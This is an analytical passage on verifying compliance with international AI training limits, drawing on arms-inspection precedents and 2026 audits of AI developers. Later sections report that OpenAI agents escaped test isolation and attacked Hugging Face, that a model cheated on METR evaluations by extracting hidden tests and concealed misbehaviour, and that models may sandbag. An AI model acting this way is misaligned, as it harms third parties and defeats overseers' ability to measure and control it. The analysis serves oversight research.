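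Carpanelli's *Can States Withhold Information About Alleged Human Rights Abuses on National Security* examines two 2014 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about a secret CIA prison in Poland. Poland would not hand over its investigation files without special guarantees of secrecy, and the Court replied that its ordinary confidentiality rules were enough. It found that Poland had breached Article 38. It also found beyond reasonable doubt that the CIA had held the two applicants at the prison, relying heavily on flight records, CIA documents and expert witnesses. An AI developer that turned down a reasonable offer of protected disclosure would likewise lose much of its excuse for withholding evidence, but a court or inspector would still need other evidence like the flight records to make a finding against it.

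### Inspectors kept out of North Korea and Syria

Arms inspectors usually have a narrower job than judges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have declared their nuclear material and are not diverting it to weapons. Under its standard agreements, its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, so the Board can act without deciding what the state is hiding.

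The International Atomic Energy Agency used this power against North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors dated samples by measuring their americium, which builds up as plutonium-241 decays and which chemists remove when they purify the metal. The results pointed to several operations over about three years. The plutonium samples also did not match the waste samples, though they should have if both came from a single batch. American satellite photographs then revealed two places that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste.

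In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council.

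The samples and the refusal supported different parts of this decision. Laboratory work on the samples showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, and would have shown this even if the inspectors had been admitted. The refusal was itself a breach, and it kept the agency from determining how wrong the declaration was. The Board did not say that North Korea had hidden any particular amount of plutonium. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, does not settle what the waste sites would have revealed, because the country had separated more plutonium by then.

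Syria's case produced a stronger finding. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. It admitted inspectors once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the destroyed building was a military one with no nuclear purpose and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria allowed no further access to the site or to three other places the agency suspected were connected to it.

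In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It based this on the uranium, the building's size and layout, a water-pumping system able to cool a reactor, and what Syria had tried to buy. Syria's refusal made the conclusion harder to rebut, because the government offered no documents to support its own account, but the agency needed physical evidence first. Syria had also refused access to the three other places, but the agency had much less evidence about them and said that it could not assess what they were. In 2025, it reported that samples from one of them contained processed natural uranium, which is consistent with the suspicion but does not prove it.

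An AI finding body could copy this approach. If chip counts, power data and a former employee's testimony pointed to a crossing, it could report that a crossing was very likely. If it had only a refusal, as it might for research speed, it could report that it was unable to verify the developer's statement. The agreement's drafters would have to decide whether that second report should oblige anyone to halt training. The IAEA's experience provides no model for this, because its Board refers such cases to the Security Council, which then decides whether to act.

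### Managed access and the report on cooperation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tries to leave states with fewer good reasons to refuse. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot turn the inspectors away. It can, however, control what they see, an arrangement called managed access. It may:

- remove sensitive papers, and cover equipment and displays;
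- switch off computers;
- limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of the chemicals that the Convention lists, and their breakdown products;
- let the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the alleged violation. For example, a company that will not open a laboratory might show the inspectors its purchase records for the ingredients.

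After the inspection, the team reports its factual findings. It must also assess the "degree and nature of access and cooperation" that the state granted, and how far these allowed the team to do its job. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, then uses the report to consider whether the state broke the Convention, a question the team does not decide.

This division works well when a refusal has an innocent explanation. Inspectors can write that they saw 30 of 40 rooms, that the state closed the other ten, citing commercial secrecy, and that it offered no alternative evidence for three of them. This is more useful to the Council than a bare statement that the state refused. A report on an AI developer could similarly distinguish the logs the company showed in redacted form from those it would not show under any conditions.

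In the Convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection, so there is no record of how the Council would treat a poor report on cooperation. Withheld evidence is also easier to detect in a room than in a log. An inspector can see a cover over a machine, but may not notice that somebody has left a week out of a digital record.

### Iraq, where the inference was wrong

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and to destroy them under UN supervision. Iraq destroyed part of its stock in secret that summer and kept poor records of the destruction. It then lied to inspectors for years, denying until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. By then inspectors had strong evidence of the programme, and Hussein Kamel, the official who had run it, was about to defect. Inspectors left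 in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under the Council's Resolution 1441, which provided that false declarations combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations.

By January 2003, UN inspectors had a long list of weapons that Iraq could not account for. Hans Blix, who led them, gave the Security Council several examples that month.

| Item | Iraq's account | The gap |
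|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Its air force used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988 | An air force document counted 13,000, leaving 6,500 bombs that would hold about 1,000 tonnes of agent |
| VX nerve agent | It dumped its last 1.5 tonnes | Iraq could not prove the dumping |
| Anthrax | It made 8,500 litres and destroyed them in 1991 | There was no convincing evidence of destruction, and Iraq could have made much more |

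The British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq listed up to 360 tonnes of bulk chemical agent and over 30,000 special munitions as unaccounted for. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush said Iraq had given no evidence that it had destroyed such stocks. American intelligence agencies had said in October 2002 that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", and estimated its chemical stock at 100 to 500 tonnes.

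The inspectors were more careful. Blix criticised Iraq's cooperation sharply, but on 14 February 2003 he said of the missing chemical agent that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". Between November and March his teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological agent. The IAEA reported no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March.

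The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. American troops later found thousands more, nearly all corroded and all made before 1991, so some of the gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons were real. But Iraq had no active stockpile of the kind intelligence agencies had described. It had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and the Survey Group found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996.

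The Survey Group also learned why Iraq, though disarmed, had behaved as if it still had banned weapons. Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. Members of the biological programme told investigators that they had poured anthrax onto the ground near one of his palaces in 1991 and had always been too afraid to admit it.

The air force document shows how the reasoning went wrong. A UN inspector found it in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi officials took it from her and did not hand it over until late 2002. In the meantime, an observer could have correctly inferred that the document was unfavourable to Iraq, since it exposed a gap of 6,500 bombs, but would have been wrong to infer that Iraq still had them. The document contradicted Iraq's count of bombs used fifteen years earlier and could not show what remained in 2003.

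A commission appointed by President Bush and led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported on the failure in March 2005. It concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It accepted that Iraq's history made suspicion reasonable, but criticized analysts for turning the suspicion into an assumption and in effect reversing the burden of proof, looking for evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. They tended to dismiss such evidence as deception when they found it. For instance, the agencies gave little weight to Kamel's statement to UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons.

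Even the corroborating evidence was weaker than it looked. Analysts had noticed that Iraqi depots were receiving more tanker trucks of a type associated with chemical weapons, and took this as a sign of renewed activity. The commission found that part of the apparent increase may have come from American satellites photographing the depots more often, and that analysts were quick to suspect the trucks because they already believed Iraq had the weapons. Evidence interpreted this way adds little to an inference from obstruction, because both depend on the same belief.

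Obstruction is strong evidence of guilt only if a guilty party is much more likely to obstruct than an innocent one, and Iraq's case did not meet that condition. Analysts concentrated on how an armed Iraq would act and hardly considered how a disarmed one would. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an analyst thought it 60% likely that Iraq had weapons before considering its obstruction, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct 90% of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would obstruct only 10% of the time, the obstruction raises the probability to 93%. If a disarmed Iraq would obstruct 80% of the time, out of fear of Iran and of its own leader, the probability rises only to 63%.

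Iraq's missing proof of destruction also failed Sharpe's requirement that a party have access to the evidence it withholds, because Iraq could not produce records it had never made. A developer that deleted its compute logs under an ordinary retention policy, before any agreement required it to keep them, would also lack access to them, and a history of evasive answers would not change what the logs had contained.

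## Can a developer disclose its data without losing its trade secrets?

The trade-secret excuse is only as strong as the risk of a leak. In the safety-margin model, where 10% of developers have crossed the trigger, the expected loss from disclosing a secret is roughly the chance of a leak multiplied by the loss a leak would cause. Suppose a developer would lose 0.5, in the same units as its margin, if rivals obtained its logs. If the finding body asks for copies and the developer thinks a leak is 50% likely, its expected loss is 0.25, and only 20% of the developers that stay silent have crossed the trigger. If one expert instead reads the logs on the developer's premises and the developer thinks a leak is 10% likely, its expected loss falls to 0.05, and every developer that stays silent has crossed.

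A developer decides whether to disclose its data based on how likely it thinks a leak is, so an untested method of protecting that data does little to weaken its excuse for withholding it, however secure the method's designers believe it to be. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper on ways to check compliance, that a refusal to cooperate could lead others to presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The IAEA's Board did not go that far with North Korea.

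### What a developer would have to show

The computation trigger requires fairly little evidence. A finding body that trusts the logs needs the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), the average speed, and enough detail to tell one training run from another. If it doubts the logs, it may also need the training recipe (the code, data and settings used to train the model) or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The research-speed trigger requires much more evidence, because no single record shows whether it has been met.

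| Evidence | What it could help establish | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and average speed | Total computation | The developer's budget and how efficiently its clusters run |
| Training recipe | Which computation belongs to the run, and whether the logs are true | How to build a similar model more cheaply |
| Test transcripts | What the AI systems can do, including research tasks | Test methods, weak points, and raw reasoning that could help train another model |
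| Weights | Whether the logs and test results belong to this model | Everything the model can do, since the rival could run it |
| Scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Whether research has doubled in pace, and why | Which methods produced the speed-up |

Trade secrets are hard to remove from evidence on research speed, because a developer would explain a speed-up by describing what it now does differently.

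### An expert who reads and reports

The simplest method needs no new technology. The developer opens its records to a neutral expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement, much as the IBA Rules allow for disputed documents, and the expert gives the finding body a written conclusion. The expert can leak anything he or she remembers or copies, and the conclusion itself may reveal confidential information.

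AI developers already share confidential material under non-disclosure agreements. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard agreement of this kind. OpenAI provided the finished model, another version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before answering. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. A finding body could not accept that condition, because it would let the developer block an unwelcome conclusion.

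The risk falls further if the expert reads the records on the developer's machines, in the developer's building, and takes away only notes and a report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement. For even more sensitive material, they suggest that an AI system could read it and give the auditors a summary. The auditors would then depend on a summary that they could not check against the original.

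On-site reading works now, but it relies on the developer to supply complete and genuine records. Interviews with staff can help to check that the records are complete and genuine. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and well precedented, though how well these work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. It is also harder to keep trade secrets out of an interview than out of a document, because an engineer who explains an odd figure may reveal the technique behind it.

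### Tests inside sealed hardware

Some chips support *confidential computing*, which means they decrypt data only inside a protected area and produce a signed record of which program is running there. A developer could load encrypted weights or logs into this area, along with a test program that both sides had inspected, and only the result would come out. A flaw or back door in the chip could expose everything that went in. The test program could also be written to hide extra information in its result.

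Both sides could instead use a jointly trusted cluster, a small set of chips that they have vetted and guard together. Baker and colleagues describe using one to repeat parts of a declared training run, while sensors in the main data centre measure power and other physical signals. A check might go as follows:

1. The developer declares the run and hands over digital fingerprints of its code, data and saved copies of the model at regular intervals. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful, but they would expose any later change.
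2. The finding body picks segments of the run at random.
3. The developer loads those segments into the trusted cluster, which repeats the training between one saved copy and the next and compares the results.
4. The finding body uses the sensor readings to estimate the data centre's total computation and checks that the declared work accounts for it.
5. The cluster reports whether everything matches, and both sides watch while technicians wipe it.

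The cluster can check a random sample of segments instead of repeating the whole run. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, a check of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one false segment. In a run of 10,000 equal segments, those 60 would take 0.6% of the original computation. The 95% figure assumes that the cluster recognises every false segment, which nobody can guarantee yet. Chips do not always give identical results when they repeat the same work, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an open problem.

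Repeating segments also cannot reveal work the developer never declared, so step 4 has to catch it. In the hypothetical, average speeds of 40% and 35% fell on opposite sides of the trigger, so the sensors would have to detect a difference of one eighth of the total. Baker and colleagues also list as a problem how to predict a cluster's best achievable speed and the power it should draw, so the part of the method this inquiry would need most is the least developed.

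Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical, and consist of security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors. The researchers conclude that the personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They base these conclusions on published work and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of a complete system.

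Sealed hardware would be less useful for measuring research speed. A trusted cluster could run an agreed test of whether a model can do research tasks, but how fast a company does research also depends on its staff, its chips and how it organises the work.

### A yes-or-no answer

The finding body could limit disclosure to whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Everything else would stay with the expert or inside the cluster. A human expert could give such an answer today, but a sealed computer could not do so reliably until researchers solve the problems above.

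Even one-word answers can reveal a great deal if there are enough of them. The cluster in the hypothetical could have performed at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten yes-or-no questions that each halved the range would narrow the total to within about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An agreement should therefore specify the question in advance and limit how often anyone may ask it. Trade authorities have a less drastic option, the non-confidential summary that exporters file under WTO rules.

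A yes-or-no answer suits a clear number better than a contested estimate, as Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks illustrates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If the trigger had been a doubling of research speed, a bare "no" would have matched Anthropic's central estimate but hidden how close the case was.

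For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version of the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### What outside reviewers saw in 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give. They recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out materially significant deception, which is the assurance a finding body would want before it ordered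 a halt. Until AAL-4 is feasible, the body would have to weigh audits alongside chip records and witnesses.

Developers have begun to give some outsiders continuing access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because tests on a finished model cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development.

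Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

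Anthropic compares this system to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot keep up with everything a frontier laboratory produces. Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks.

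OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. The independence of embedded evaluators is also disputed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with it, and that other evaluators have published an open letter against such ties.

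METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what a developer will show outsiders. It followed an accident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

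| Matter | What OpenAI made available | What the reviewers lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents | The internal research model behind the other 95%, which OpenAI had shut down |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and its handling of the affair |
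| Publication | Thirty excerpts of raw reasoning | The remaining raw excerpts from a private report with over 100, and some facts about how the internal model was trained |

According to METR's proposals, as reported by The Decoder, a thorough investigation would also have required being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The visits show how a reviewer can test records that the company selects. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts. After the reviewers noted that the set was incomplete, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that were chosen more broadly and overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A finding body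 could likewise compare a developer's compute logs with power records that the developer had not prepared for it.

The team still could not read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. An AI-written summary of a developer's secret logs would raise the same doubt, particularly if the developer had built the model that wrote it.

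METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A finding body with a treaty right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What developers still have to fear

Developers reply that someone always has to read some of the material, and that readers can pass on what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest any outsider has come to examining the second trigger. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified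 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern about helping others go faster deserves more weight than an ordinary trade-secret claim, because a leak that sped up other developers would defeat the purpose of an agreement to limit training.

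The redactions also affect whether METR's finding would meet the second trigger, which requires that AI itself has doubled the pace of research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR put the acceleration at a factor of about 1.3 to 3 and attributed most of it to AI. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the gain, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.6. Other governments would have to accept an expert's judgement on that point without seeing the basis for it.

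Someone who reviews a developer's trade secrets may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who move to industry and for industry staff who become auditors. These periods can delay a move, but an auditor may still remember a training method when the period ends. A confidentiality agreement may also be hard to enforce against someone who has left the country.

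Espionage is a bigger worry for an international body than for METR, because some of its experts might come from rival states. In 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly guards against such misuse by letting a state reject individual inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. An AI agreement could let developers object to named experts on the same terms. A developer that had opened its records to METR could then hardly claim that no outsider may read them, though it could still distrust a particular expert.

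A published conclusion can also reveal more than its author intends. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI treated part of one agent's screen name as intellectual property, so METR replaced that part with "[big]". In the Anthropic assessment, METR found it hard even to describe some redactions without revealing what they covered.

### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

When people inspect a developer's data by reading documents, a more thorough inspection generally carries a greater risk of a leak, because a finding body that wants to be surer will ask for more records and more readers. Suppose that each reader has an independent 2% chance of causing a leak, and that the developer's loss from a leak is still 0.5. With one reader, the expected loss is 0.01, and in the safety-margin model only developers that crossed the trigger refuse. With ten readers, the chance of a leak rises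 to about 18% and the expected loss to about 0.09, and only about 55% of the developers that refuse have crossed the trigger. A more thorough inspection would therefore establish more if the developer agreed to it, but a refusal would be weaker evidence that the developer had crossed the trigger.

Sealed hardware might eventually avoid this trade-off by checking every log in a run and reporting only one word. A finding body can also gain assurance without exposing more of the developer's secrets by comparing the logs with outside evidence, such as shipping records. Similarly, managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state prove its case by other means.

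A finding body can also ask in stages. It could start by sending one expert the developer doesn't object to, who would read the compute logs on site and report only whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. It would ask for the training recipe, or to send a wider team, only if that expert could not tell. The first request poses little risk to the developer, so refusing it would be fairly strong evidence against the developer. Granting it but later refusing to hand over the recipe would be much weaker evidence. There is no comparably small first request for assessing research speed, since METR's researchers were still uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data.

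## Could a refusal show that a training threshold was crossed?

Sharpe's conditions and the WTO rulings on facts available require some evidence besides the refusal. The amount a finding body could collect depends on what the trigger measures. The hypothetical agreement has one trigger for computation and one for research speed. Drafters could also borrow a trigger from the companies' own safety rules, which restrict a model once tests show it has a dangerous capability such as hacking.

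### A limit on computation

Outsiders can collect more evidence about computation than about anything else a developer does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption, public sources, inspections and whistleblower reports.

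In the hypothetical inquiry, the company crossed the threshold if its chips averaged more than about 38.6% of their peak speed. Comparable clusters average 36%, but the former engineer puts this one at 40%. A fact-finder who thought both sources credible might put the probability of a crossing at 50%. The logs would settle the question, so refusing to show them even to one neutral expert would weigh heavily against the company.

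The logs matter less for this purpose when the threshold is far below what the cluster can do. At 36% of peak speed, the same chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than eight hours, so nobody would need to know their exact speed. The dispute would be about whether the chips had trained a new model or answered customers' queries with an old one, which outside estimates cannot show. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips to find out.

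Estimates based on known chips can also be too low if a developer has hidden others. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large dispersed collections of chips, as a separate task from checking known ones. A refusal to open the known site's logs is hardly evidence of a hidden site unless something else points to one, such as a shipment of chips that nobody can trace.

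### A test for a dangerous capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling risky models, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Someone has to test the model to determine this, because it can't be measured from power use, and the result depends on how the testing is done.

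In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR produced three estimates of the time horizon, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

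| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose an agreement set a trigger at 40 hours. The standard method would put the model below the trigger, and the other two would put it above. Discarding the runs also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which would have been the most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

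A developer could therefore submit the 11.3-hour figure to a finding body in good faith, withhold the transcripts, and leave the question open. The body could not check which runs the developer had scored as cheating, or whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

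Withholding the transcripts would not show that the model's horizon had passed 40 hours. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and a company might well want to hide that from customers even if the model's true horizon was 11 hours.

The developer may also never have run the test. Suppose two in five developers have not run it, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Among those that have, suppose 90% of the developers that crossed and 10% of those that did not would refuse an offer of protected disclosure. Then 94% of the developers that crossed would produce nothing, as would 46% of the others, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 2. A developer that suspects the result would be unfavorable also has a reason not to run the test.

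The finding body could get round this problem by asking to test the model, since that request does not depend on whether a record exists. It would need a version without the usual safeguards, because tests of the public product alone would mostly measure its refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking.

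A model may also deliberately perform badly in a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to draw out the model's real ability or using a "conservative upper bound". This is sensible for a company that can keep testing, but a finding body that applied the upper bound to METR's second estimate would have to assume a horizon of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Almost any trigger would count as crossed.

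One proposal would replace contested tests with a single number. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower values mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, that a recent model reached about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

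Outsiders would find a limit of 0.70 harder to check than an equally precise-looking limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because they would have nothing like shipping records or power data to use. The test data come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify the figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki also accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A finding body would need both the model and the private test data, which a developer could plausibly call trade secrets.

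### A limit on research speed

Even full cooperation might not settle whether AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

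METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the total pace would have to rise by a factor of 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled it. That factor is above METR's central estimate but well inside its interval. A careful panel with all of METR's evidence could have decided either way.

Without access, the body making the finding would have very little evidence. Evidence about chips and electricity would not help, because METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so outsiders could not have dated them. Employees could testify, but their impressions may be unreliable. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive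 on average, while METR put the company's overall rate of improvement at about double.

The refusal would then be almost the only evidence, which was not enough for the Appellate Body in the Canadian paper case. A fact-finding body would have the least corroborating evidence in the inquiry where it most needed the developer's records.

Drafters could reduce the difficulty by choosing a trigger that a witness can observe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legal speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) describes the limit as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. An engineer would know whether colleagues had used the new model for that work on day 20, and the company's access records would show it. A refusal to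 produce those records could support the engineer's account, much as a refusal to produce compute logs could support testimony about chip speed.

### From 50% to 60% or 90%

In the computation case, the finding body started with a 50% probability that the threshold had been crossed. A refusal to send copies of the logs, with the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise that to 60%. A refusal of protected disclosure, with a ratio of 9, would raise it to 90%. Courts rarely attach numbers to standards of proof, but the usual rough equivalents show that the outcome depends heavily on which standard the agreement adopts.

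| Standard of proof | Rough equivalent | Ratio of 1.5 (60%) | Ratio of 9 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Met | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence, an intermediate American standard | About 75% | Not met | Met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | Not met | Not met |

If the finding body ordered developers to halt when the probability that they had crossed the threshold was 60%, it would be wrong about 40 of every 100, compared with 10 of every 100 at 90%. To raise the probability from 50% to 95%, a refusal would have to be 19 times as likely from a developer that had crossed the threshold as from one that had not.

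Based on public claims, the probability that the research-speed threshold was crossed might be only 10%. Even a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise it only to 50%, which would not meet the lowest standard in the table.

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, the finding body should order a halt when the odds of a crossing exceed the harm of a mistaken halt divided by the harm of a missed crossing. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful, a halt is justified above a 10% probability, and a body that already put the probability at 50% should have acted without waiting for a refusal. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they would presumably tolerate many mistaken halts. A government that thinks the danger remote, or fears that a rival will overtake its companies, would want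 to be much closer to certain.

### When developers "cannot rule out" a crossing

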